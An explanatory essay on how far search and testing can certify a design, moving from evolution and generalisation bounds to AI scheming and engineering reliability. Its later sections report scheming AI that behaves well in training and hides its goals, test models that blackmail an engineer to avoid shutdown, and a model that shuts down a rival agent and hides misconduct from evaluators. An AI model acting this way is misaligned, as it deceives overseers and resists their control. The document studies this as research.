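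Wesley Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit, criticizing Dembski's earlier work on "complex specified information", pointed out that he calculated probabilities in two ways, sometimes from the known causes of an event and sometimes as if all outcomes were equally likely. The choice could decide whether an object seemed to need a designer. The search for a search has a similar weakness. The inequality r ≤ p/q comes from counting searches in a collection. As with Bertrand's chords, the count gives a probability only if we know how the draw is made, and nobody has identified a process that draws searches at random from such a collection.

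The mathematics still holds despite these replies, and so does a useful part of the interpretation. No search method is good at everything, and a method that does far better than chance must suit its problem. When a programmer writes a scoring function that leads step by step to a known answer, much of the credit belongs to the programmer. In biology, the search method suits the problem because of chemistry, since similar sequences tend to fold into similar shapes and therefore to function similarly. One can still ask why the laws of nature allow this, but the theorems can't measure how surprising it is without a probability distribution over possible laws.

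### How much information selection can gain

Even when selection can find an uphill path, it may not be able to specify every detail of an organism. Each generation produces a limited number of offspring, and selection works only through differences in how many offspring each of them has.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure the information that selection has put into a population by how far it has changed the probabilities of different outcomes from what they would be without selection. If selection fixes n particular DNA letters, it has supplied 2n bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so it could hold at most about 6 billion bits. It probably holds much less, since much of the sequence may be more or less random.

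In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early estimate of how fast selection accumulates information. He related the information gained when a gene spreads to the number of deaths (or missing offspring) needed to spread it. He concluded that selection had accumulated about 100 million bits in the ancestors of higher organisms in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began, or about 0.2 bits per year.

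*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits the physicist David MacKay with showing that sexual reproduction can raise the limit. Without it, helpful mutations in different individuals compete, and all but one line eventually die out. Recombination, the mixing of parents' genes, can bring these mutations together in one descendant. In MacKay's model, where fitness is the number of good genes, an asexual population gains about one bit per generation, while a sexual one with G genes can gain up to about √G bits, or about 100 bits for 10,000 genes.

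Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents, and C measures how unequal individuals' chances of reproducing are. If only some individuals reproduce, and those that do reproduce equally, C is the selection pressure in bits. An asexual population of 10,000 under a pressure of 0.01 bits could therefore gain at most 100 bits in a generation.

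Only weak selection comes close to this limit. In the most extreme case of strong selection, only one individual among N reproduces, the one carrying a helpful mutation. The pressure and the gain are then both log2 N bits, so each bit of pressure yields one bit of information. Weak selection can yield up to N bits per bit of pressure. Strong selection is wasteful because it mostly makes the mutation spread faster, which uses up offspring but adds no information once the mutation has taken over. Earlier limits were stricter because they came from models that left out chance.

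Selection also has to maintain its gains, because mutation constantly damages them. In the model Hledík and colleagues use, holding one DNA letter firmly in place takes μ/ln 2 bits of selection pressure per generation, where μ is the mutation rate per letter. Humans acquire about 1.2 × 10^-8 mutations per letter per generation. At that rate, a pressure of one bit, which means losing half of all offspring to selection, would hold about 58 million letters in place, or about 2 per cent of the genome. This percentage is a rough guide because the model assumes one copy of each gene and treats each letter separately.

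Looser control requires much less selection pressure. In one simulation, 1,000 sites each had a better and a worse version, and fitness depended on how many better versions an individual carried. Selection on each site was weak, supplying only 0.088 bits, so a site had the better version about two-thirds of the time. Still, a typical individual had about 670 better versions, more than ten standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance. Maintaining this took only about 0.001 bits of selection pressure per generation. Selection can thus control a trait quite precisely while leaving almost every site that affects it uncertain.

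### The drift barrier

Genetic drift sets another limit on precision. A mutation that raises the average number of offspring by one part in a million will usually disappear, because luck has a far larger effect on how many offspring its first few carriers leave.

Consider animals with two copies of each gene, and let a be the fraction by which one copy of a mutation raises the expected number of offspring. Kimura showed that the chance of a new mutation spreading to the whole population is approximately

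2a / (1 − e^(−4Na))

As a approaches zero, this approaches 1/(2N), the chance for a mutation with no effect. Harmful mutations have a negative a. N is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. It can be far smaller than the actual population. For humans it is only about 10,000, largely because our ancestors were few.

For a helpful mutation and an equally harmful one, the two chances of spreading differ by a factor of e^(4Na). This is the filter strength of natural selection for mutations of that size. If mutations in both directions are equally common, it also determines how often a site will have the better version in the long run. For a population of 10,000:

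| Size of effect (a) | Chance of spreading if helpful, relative to no effect | Chance of spreading if harmful, relative to no effect | Filter strength | Sites with the better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.00005 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.0005 | 20 | 0.00000004 | 500 million | over 99.9999% |

In the middle row, the effect is 1/(2N), which here is 0.00005, or one extra child in 20,000. At ten times that effect, selection is an almost perfect filter. At a tenth of it, harmful mutations spread nearly as often as helpful ones. Improvement therefore tends to stop when the remaining gains are smaller than about 1/(2N). Michael Lynch, an evolutionary geneticist, calls this limit the *drift barrier*.

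Lynch's best-known evidence concerns mutation rates. Since most mutations that have any effect are harmful, selection favours enzymes that copy and repair DNA more accurately. But each improvement prevents fewer harmful mutations than the last, and eventually the benefit is too small for selection to act on. Selection can act on smaller benefits in larger populations, so their DNA copying should become more accurate.

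The mutation rates that Lynch and coworkers have collected tend to fall as effective population size rises. They vary by a factor of several hundred across the species measured, from single-celled organisms to mammals. The human mutation rate per generation is about 55 times higher than that of *E. coli*, which has an effective population size of over 10^8.

This pattern is good evidence for the drift barrier but not proof. Researchers often estimate effective population size by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate, so an error that makes the rate too high also makes the population look too small. Such errors could produce some of the pattern by themselves. A human generation also involves many more cell divisions than a bacterial one, so the higher human rate doesn't mean our cells make more mistakes each time they copy their DNA. Lynch's argument concerns the rate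 per generation, because selection acts on the mutations that offspring inherit.

### What natural selection tests

Even a perfectly accurate filter selects only for what it tests. Natural selection tests whether a gene's carriers reproduced in the environments where they lived. A gene that increases fertility early in life can spread even if it causes disease in old age, because its carriers have passed it on by then. If the specification is a long and healthy life, such a gene is a false pass.

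Designs that did equally well in the past can also do differently when conditions change. All the high peaks in the landscape that Papkou and colleagues measured had strong resistance to trimethoprim, and populations that started from the same variant often ended on different peaks. Two of the mutations found among these peaks still gave resistance to a chemically modified version of the drug, but a third did not. The original test could not have revealed this difference, so which bacteria would survive the new drug depended on which peak their ancestors had happened to reach.

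## How far training fits a neural network to its specification

Like natural selection, training builds a neural network through many small improvements. The network's design is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In *gradient descent*, the usual training method, a program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and adjusts all the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of steps, the network usually fits its training examples well. But the specification also covers inputs outside those examples. A network *generalises* if it does well on those inputs too, and *overfits* if it doesn't.

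### A prediction that failed

The formula for choosing from a fixed list seems to predict which of the two will happen. Suppose an image classifier has 10 million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number. There are at most 2^320,000,000 such networks, so ln H is about 222 million. If a network labels all m of its training images correctly, and we want 99 per cent confidence that its error rate on new images is at most e, the formula requires

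m ≥ (222,000,000 + 4.6)/e

For an error rate of 5 per cent, that is about 4.4 billion images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images, yet networks of this size trained on it correctly label well over 90 per cent of new photographs.

The theorem is still true, because it shows only that 4.4 billion images would be enough, not that so many are needed. But neither the theorem nor a longer list of networks can explain why 50,000 are enough. The same kinds of network can fit photographs with randomly assigned labels, so the list contains many networks that fit the training images and fail on everything else, and training must somehow avoid them.

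### Weighting the list in advance

The original derivation gives every bad alternative on the list the same small chance, d/H, of slipping through. We can divide up the risk differently. Before seeing any examples, give each function h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then allow a bad function a chance of d × P(h) of fitting all the examples by luck. The total risk is still at most d, and the requirement for each function becomes

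(1 − e)^m ≤ d × P(h)

which holds whenever

m ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d))/e

The only change is that ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln H. If all H functions have the same weight, 1/H, the two formulas are the same. If the weights differ, a function with a large weight needs far fewer examples than one with a small weight. With 50,000 images, a 5 per cent error rate and 99 per cent confidence, the formula covers any function whose weight is at least 2^−3,600.

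We can set the weights by choosing a code for describing functions and giving each function with a K-bit description the weight 2^−K. These weights add up to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another. The 50,000 images are then enough for any function that fits them and has a description of at most 3,600 bits (450 bytes), no matter how many parameters the network has.

The guarantee holds for any choice of weights, as long as they are fixed before anyone looks at the examples, though a poor choice makes it weak. If the weights could be chosen afterwards, someone could give all the weight to whatever function training found, and 92 examples would seem, by the formula, to be enough to certify it.

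Most networks make some mistakes on their training examples. For them, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give the corresponding standard result:

true error rate − training error rate ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / 2m)

### Do networks favour simple functions?

The weighted formula helps only if training tends to find functions with short descriptions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on a problem small enough to analyse in detail. They trained networks to learn functions that take seven yes-or-no values and give a yes-or-no answer. The seven values have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Each network learned from 64 of the combinations and was tested on the other 64. For any target, 2^64 functions fit the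 training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better on the test than tossing a coin.

Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time, to find out which functions are most likely before training. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. A particular simple function was far more likely to turn up than a particular complex one, with the chance falling roughly as 2^−K. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. These effects cancel, so the network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, even though there are vastly more complex functions.

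The cancellation has to be nearly exact. If the chance fell as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 32 times as likely as functions of complexity 50. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. With the weakest bias they examined, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as an average one, but this did not offset the number of complex functions. After training, these networks typically settled on functions more complex than the target, and they made many more mistakes on simple targets than the strongly biased networks did. Both kinds of network did badly when the target was very complex.

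This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because Mingard and colleagues changed the bias and kept the rest of the network the same. They saw the same trend in networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, which made more errors when their initial parameters came from a wider range. These image problems are too large for the full calculation, though, and the networks were far simpler than a language model. Mingard and colleagues also claim to explain only why large networks generalise at all. They expect that much of the recent progress in large models comes from other biases introduced by the training method.

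One study compared training by gradient descent with setting a network's parameters at random until some setting fits the data. To a first approximation, both methods find the same functions with the same probabilities. So for networks like those in the study, we can predict the result of training by counting parameter settings rather than functions.

### Guarantees for language models

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The tokens in a document depend on one another, so the first guarantees for such models used whole documents as the examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave guarantees for models with over 800 million parameters. A bound is vacuous if it guarantees no better performance than guessing. But a modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. According to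 Finzi and colleagues, the descriptions of the models had to be over 100 times shorter than the originals, which severely impaired the models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) used individual tokens instead, which provided over a trillion examples and led to guarantees for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-based method and worked through a typical case. The model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens, and a rounding procedure stores each parameter in three bits, so describing the model takes only 0.15 bits per training token. Error is usually measured as the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next). Guessing among 50,000 tokens scores about 11, and a good model scores about 2 on its training text. The method guarantees that the model's score on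 new text is at most 1.8 higher. On average, the model therefore gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 7 in training and at least 1 in 45 on new text, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing.

This guarantee covers the next token in contexts taken from the training text, but not the quality of whole passages that the model writes, which Finzi and colleagues think may matter more.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives guarantees for complete answers after further training. The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, which produced a strong "teacher". They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher while changing very few parameters, and rounded each change to one of five levels.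 The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, and its description was on average 14,796 times shorter than the teacher's.

Because the original model was fixed in advance, only the description of the changes counts towards ln(1/P(h)). The training sets had between 439,000 and 2.5 million tasks. At 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed accuracy on new tasks was 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small set of parameters without a teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15 per cent lower on average.

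The formula doesn't depend on how much searching it took to find the student. A teacher can try any number of strategies without weakening the guarantee, as long as the student's description is short. By contrast, a coding agent that revises its program after each score needs more tests, because its list must include every program it might have written. The two results agree because there are few short descriptions, so they also form a short list.

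*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies the same idea to filters, in this case language models that judge whether another model's answer is safe. Its best method makes a very small adjustment to an existing judge, which takes only 80 bits in one example. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. On BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled answers, the small adjustments guaranteed error rates of at most 16.9 to 22.6 per cent, depending on the judge. LoRA's upper limit was 100 per cent, which guaranteed nothing, although its judges' error rates in tests were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower.

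The standard formula for an 80-bit adjustment adds about 1 percentage point to the training error with 300,000 examples, and about 19 points with the 792 examples in the smallest collection. Most of the guaranteed error on BeaverTails must therefore come from mistakes the judges make. A judge that was wrong on 16.9 per cent of both safe and unsafe answers would have a filter strength of 4.9, or 2.3 bits.

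Guarantees of this kind require the original model to be fixed in advance, so it cannot have been trained on the same examples. Lamb and colleagues state this requirement explicitly. It is easy to break because public collections of problems often end up in the text that developers use to train language models. The guarantees may therefore be too strong for models that have already seen the questions.

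### What a low average error leaves open

All these guarantees apply only to average error on new examples from the same source as the training examples. Zhu and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues both say that theirs no longer apply if users' requests change. The inequality behind quantilizers still gives some protection when the change is small. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in training, the error rate is at most k times as high. But no value of k covers an input that could never have come up in training.

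An average can also hide rare failures. If one input in a million contains a signal that makes a network misbehave, the network's average error rate rises by only one in a million. Under the weighted formula, ruling out an error rate that low for a function with a 1,000-bit description would take about 700 million examples, and the network would have to get them all right.

For an image classifier, a failure of this kind may be a mislabelled photograph. A much more serious failure would be an AI system that behaved well throughout training and then acted differently once it had a chance to pursue some other goal.

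### Counting possible goals

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, examined this possibility in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. A *schemer* is an AI system that behaves well in training because doing so will help it to achieve some other goal later. Carlsmith's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to earn high reward.
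3. So there are more possible schemers with high reward than there are other systems with high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to select a schemer.

A schemer and an honest system both pass the tests used in training, so the filter strength in the odds rule is 1, and passing is no evidence about which one we have. The odds after training then depend on how readily training produces each kind, which Carlsmith estimates by counting goals.

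Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which argued that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. Their example was a network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has about 430 million digits. Only roughly one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets at least half of the other problems right, yet networks trained on this task do learn to add.

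Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training set but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on new examples and got networks that fitted the training set almost perfectly but did about as well as chance elsewhere. The parameters of these bad networks were often close to those of good networks found by ordinary training, including one with 98.5 per cent accuracy on new examples.

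Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments wrongly treat all the possibilities as equally likely, when nothing in training makes them so. They also doubt that a network stores a goal in one place, like a setting that could take any value. They think a network learns many habits of behaviour, which people may or may not find it useful to sum up as a goal.

Carlsmith commented on a draft that a looser version of the argument was more convincing. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some account of why training would avoid it. Carlsmith concedes that this version is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope answer that someone could make the same argument about overfitting, where experience has shown it to be wrong.

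Their answer works well against the claim that training must produce schemers because there are more of them, but it is weaker against the looser version of that claim. An overfitted network fails when tested on new examples, which is how researchers know that networks seldom overfit badly. A schemer would pass such a test whenever it had a reason to, so decades of good test results are much weaker evidence about scheming than about overfitting.

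### Functions, algorithms and goals

Defenders of the argument also reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted algorithms instead of functions, because training searches over algorithms and many algorithms can compute the same function. Adding two numbers takes a short program. A function that gives the right answers to 992 problems and arbitrary answers to all the rest needs a table with almost 100 million entries. If all programs have the same very large number of bits, a function that needs only a few of them leaves the rest free to take any value, so far more programs compute that function than compute any function that needs a table. Counting algorithms therefore predicts that networks will learn to add, which agrees with Mingard and colleagues' experiments.

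This answers the comparison with overfitting, but it doesn't show that schemers are likely. We would have to count the algorithms for schemers too, and a rough calculation shows what the result would depend on. Suppose that training favours an algorithm of K bits in proportion to 2^−K. Let k be the number of bits needed to describe the intended goal. A schemer can have any goal, and the weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1, but it also needs s extra bits for the reasoning that makes it behave well in training. If everything else is the same, then

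weight of all schemers / weight of the intended system ≤ 2^(−s) / 2^(−k) = 2^(k − s)

If the intended goal takes k = 30 bits and the extra reasoning a schemer needs takes s = 20, schemers could be up to a thousand times as likely as the intended system. If the two numbers are swapped, schemers are at most a thousandth as likely. Nobody has measured either number. Learning from human writing probably makes k smaller, because a model that predicts such text well must represent much of what people want. It may also make s smaller, because the text contains many examples of people hiding their aims.

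The numbers also depend on the language in which we describe the algorithms. Belrose and Pope make this objection to the related claim that schemers are likely because they can have very simple goals. Calling schemers "simpler" helps predict the result of training only if training favours that kind of simplicity. They mention that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. This would count against schemers, which must change their behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody can stop them. We don't know how much it should lower the odds, since networks can learn sharp distinctions when training rewards them.

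Participants in a 2026 online exchange disagreed about whether there is a right way to measure the space of goals. The sceptic compared the question to Bertrand's chord problem, in which the probability depends on how the chords are drawn. The opponent replied that almost any measure gives friendly goals a tiny share, unless someone has built very specific information into it. The sceptic answered that perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs.

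The two sides turned out to be closer than they first seemed. The defender of counting guessed, only as an illustration, that a superintelligent network with random parameters would have a negligible chance of being friendly. The chance might be about 20 per cent for a network built from a model trained on human text, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. On these figures, nearly all of the final probability comes from the details of training rather than from the count.

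Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, goes further and likens the argument to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Developers start from existing systems and from data that people have mostly produced, rather than drawing minds at random, so the systems they can reach are a tiny and unusual part of the space. This defeats the claim that friendly systems are too rare to find, just as cumulative selection defeats the claim about proteins. But natural selection tests whether a protein works, whereas training tests a system's goals only through its behaviour. Gyges also accepts that a system that learns about human values may not have good values itself.

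The disagreement is therefore about what training selects for, and how strongly, among systems that behave equally well on the training examples. Counting those systems can't settle the question, but experiments can help.

### What the experiments show

The older experiments used simple games. In the best-known one, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, a network learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the network still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward gave no evidence about which the network had learned. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

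Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since studied the same problem in language models. Some of its tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests on average.

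| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

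Thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situations helped surprisingly little. The advice data consisted of ordinary conversations in which a person, not the model, had to make the difficult choice, yet it worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used one twenty-eighth as much text.

Of the two models that misbehaved about 1 per cent of the time, the one trained on advice did better on a broader automatic assessment of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve results on separate audits. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

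So models with low misbehaviour scores could still have learned different things, which supports the counting argument's premise that many different systems can fit the same tests. But the outcome was far from random, because it depended heavily on the training data. Misbehaviour was about 1 per cent when Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to follow Anthropic's written principles as a final step, and 19 per cent when the developers left that step out.

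Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came mainly from what the model had learned before its safety training, perhaps from science fiction about rebellious machines. Most of the safety training at the time consisted of conversations, and it did not fully cover situations where the model acted on its own. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

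These results concern behaviour, so they can't rule out a scheming model that recognises when it is being tested. But they show that developers can change how a model acts in situations far from its training data, which matters more for the dispute than the number of possible goals. Most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

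The Japanese outlet ITmedia reports in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour in its most capable models from "very low" to "low". In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, Claude Mythos 5 had shut down a competing AI agent and hidden some of its own misconduct from the evaluation.

METR reviewed this assessment in October 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the review questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk is low.

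The risk of a catastrophe from misalignment can be low even when nobody is sure of a model's goals, because the model must both have harmful goals and be able to act on them. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has such goals and a 1 per cent chance that a model with those goals could cause a catastrophe, the risk is 0.1 per cent. If more capable models raise the second figure to 50 per cent, the risk becomes 5 per cent, even though harmful goals are no more likely. To bring it back to 0.1 per cent, developers would need evidence that the chance of harmful goals was only 0.2 per cent. Going from 10 to 0.2 per cent takes about 5.8 bits of evidence, and a test provides none if a model hiding harmful goals would pass it as easily as an honest one.

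## Human designers and the limits of testing

An aircraft company usually builds only a few prototypes of one design, because it can't build a million random airliners and keep the ones that fly. The prototypes usually fly at the first attempt. The company's engineers raise p by rejecting nearly all bad designs before building anything, and they lower f by choosing tests that few of the remaining bad designs can pass.

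### How engineers improve the odds

Designers make their early rejections mostly by using theory. Anyone who knows how lift depends on speed and wing area can calculate in a minute whether a wing is too small. The designs they build therefore come from the tiny part of the design space that satisfies the equations.

Testing parts separately saves work in the same way as locking Ashby's wheels one at a time. If an airliner has 20 systems and half of all attempts at each system are good, getting them all right on the bench takes about 40 attempts. Testing only complete aircraft would take about a million of them. Bench tests can also be harsher than any flight, which lowers f. But they reveal little about how the systems affect one another, so someone still has to fly the whole aircraft.

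A safety margin allows for errors in the theory. Suppose a strut has to carry 10 tonnes, and the actual strength of struts varies around the calculated strength with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. A strut designed to carry exactly 10 tonnes breaks half the time, while one designed for 15 tonnes breaks about one time in 2,300.

Regulators require the structure of a large airliner to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. In February 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 on the ground to check this, and a wing broke at about 1.45 times the expected load. The company added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement, and the aircraft received its certificate that December. The original wing would have passed a test at the expected load, but so would much weaker wings.

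Engineers can break one wing in a test and draw conclusions about a whole fleet because they understand why wings break. A new wing that holds at 1.5 times its expected load will also hold at lower loads. But a program that sorts 150 numbers correctly may still fail on 100, so passing a harder test doesn't guarantee that software will pass all the easier ones.

Engineers also learn from each failure. They improve the design, which raises p, and add a new test that catches the old fault, which lowers f. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives figures for a program that other researchers repeatedly tested and repaired. After the first repair it failed on 98 per cent of inputs, after the third on 0.26 per cent, and after the sixth on 0.08 per cent. The early repairs reduced the failure rate the most because common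 faults show up first.

### Designs that come with an explanation

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Search versus design* (2020) that engineers have a further advantage because design produces an artefact together with a simple and accurate account of how it works, whereas search produces an artefact that has only scored well on tests.

In this view, designers alternate between building something that works and dividing it into parts that each have a short, true description. A programmer who uses a database needs to know about rows and tables but not about the bits in the computer's memory. Someone who wants to check the database itself can examine its smaller parts, which have descriptions of their own. Most working programs are tangled, and a search that scores programs only on performance does not favour those that can be divided this way.

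Flint's example is a neural network trained to sort whole numbers. It passes every test, but any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and nobody knows what the network does beyond them. Flint would not trust it with people's lives without examining its internals to find out how it sorts. The US aviation regulator likewise approves a new aircraft based partly on tests and partly on the manufacturer's description of each subsystem.

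In terms of the odds rule, the description is a second filter. It works differently from a test, so its mistakes are less likely to coincide with the test's.

Critics of the distinction between search and design point out that most artefacts come from both. An engineer designs a part, tests it and changes it several times. Over the years, a company's successive products can look much like a local search. Designers may also search among ideas without noticing. Flint took notes during about five hours of programming and reported that the work felt more like following familiar recipes than searching, but this was one person's impression of one simple project.

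A more serious objection is that an explanation can also come from a search. If a system generates pairs of artefacts and explanations and keeps the pairs that people find convincing, selection will favour persuasive explanations whether or not they are true. Defenders of the distinction accept this, but reply that an explanation has to be true even though, like an air conditioner's manual, it doesn't have to make the artefact work. They want explanations to be built up piece by piece along with the artefact, and nobody yet knows how to automate that.

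Designers' explanations can also be wrong. During the programming session, Flint took an error code to mean that a login had failed, which is its usual meaning, and spent some time changing the login. Flint then discovered by experiment that the service was returning that code for projects that didn't exist. So design still needs testing, and the distinction seems to be one of degree.

### An evolved circuit and an evolved antenna

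Two well-known devices from the 1990s and 2000s came from search with very little explanation. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It ran on a chip whose connections a computer can rewrite, in a corner of 100 cells described by 1,800 bits. Thompson loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored how well the output voltage distinguished the two frequencies. After several thousand generations the circuit did this almost perfectly, without the clock engineers normally use to measure time.

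The circuit relied on physical quirks of that piece of silicon. Some of the cells it needed had no ordinary connection through which they could affect the output. It worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, and it was reliable only over a range of about 10 degrees Celsius. The circuit was a good design if the specification was to distinguish the tones on that corner of that chip at room temperature, but a false pass if it was supposed to work on any chip of that model.

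Thompson and Paul Layzell later worked out much, but not all, of how the circuit operated. In other searches, Thompson tested every candidate on several chips at different temperatures, and the resulting circuits worked under a wider range of conditions.

The other device is an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006. A program proposed shapes for a bent-wire antenna, and simulation software scored how well each would send and receive at the mission's two frequencies in the required directions. When the planned orbit changed, the team altered the scoring and had a new design in about a month. They built the antennas, measured them in a chamber that absorbs radio reflections, and ran the usual spaceflight tests. All three satellites carried the evolved design, and it worked in orbit.

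The antenna looks like a crumpled paper clip, and no designer chose its bends for a reason. But the simulator used a well-tested theory of electromagnetism, which applies to odd shapes as well as neat ones. The search could not exploit a quirk of one piece of wire, because the simulator didn't model such quirks. It could have exploited errors in the simulator, but the measurements in the chamber would probably have revealed those. Thompson's search could exploit any peculiarity of one chip because it tested candidates on real hardware, even though such testing sounds stricter than simulation.

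Both specifications were also modest. A satellite with a poor antenna loses data, and its builders can measure the signal in every direction that matters before launch. Testing is much less adequate when failures must be extremely rare.

### What a clean record can prove

Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The 3/n formula implies that a system must run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to give 95 per cent confidence in such a rate. A thousand copies running day and night would still need about 340 years.

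Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A system that only just met it would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the way programs improve as faults are repaired. The repaired program described earlier became about four times as reliable with each repair. If that trend continued and the program processed ten inputs a second, it would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) For the six programs they examined, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

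The problem is less severe for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the target rate falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually need longer to process each one, and that someone also has to check each answer. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a company that merely follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

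N-version programming doesn't solve the problem, because shared failures can be too rare to show up in testing. Suppose two versions would fail together once in 10 billion hours if they were independent, but actually fail together once in 10 million. Butler and Finelli point out that a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in another 1993 paper, on validating "ultrahigh dependability". Their argument starts from a tester who knows nothing about a system's failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure,

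chance of surviving another u hours = t/(t + u)

A year without failure therefore gives only an even chance of another such year. To put the chance of failure in the next hour at one in a billion, a tester needs about a billion hours, or 114,000 years, of running without failure. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice and from the structure of the system. They concluded that combining this evidence with testing helps but is not enough to establish such a low chance of failure.

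### Starting with some confidence

Engineers, however, know something about a product before they test it. They may have a proof, a simple design or a long history with similar products. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed, combines such evidence with test results while assuming as little as possible.

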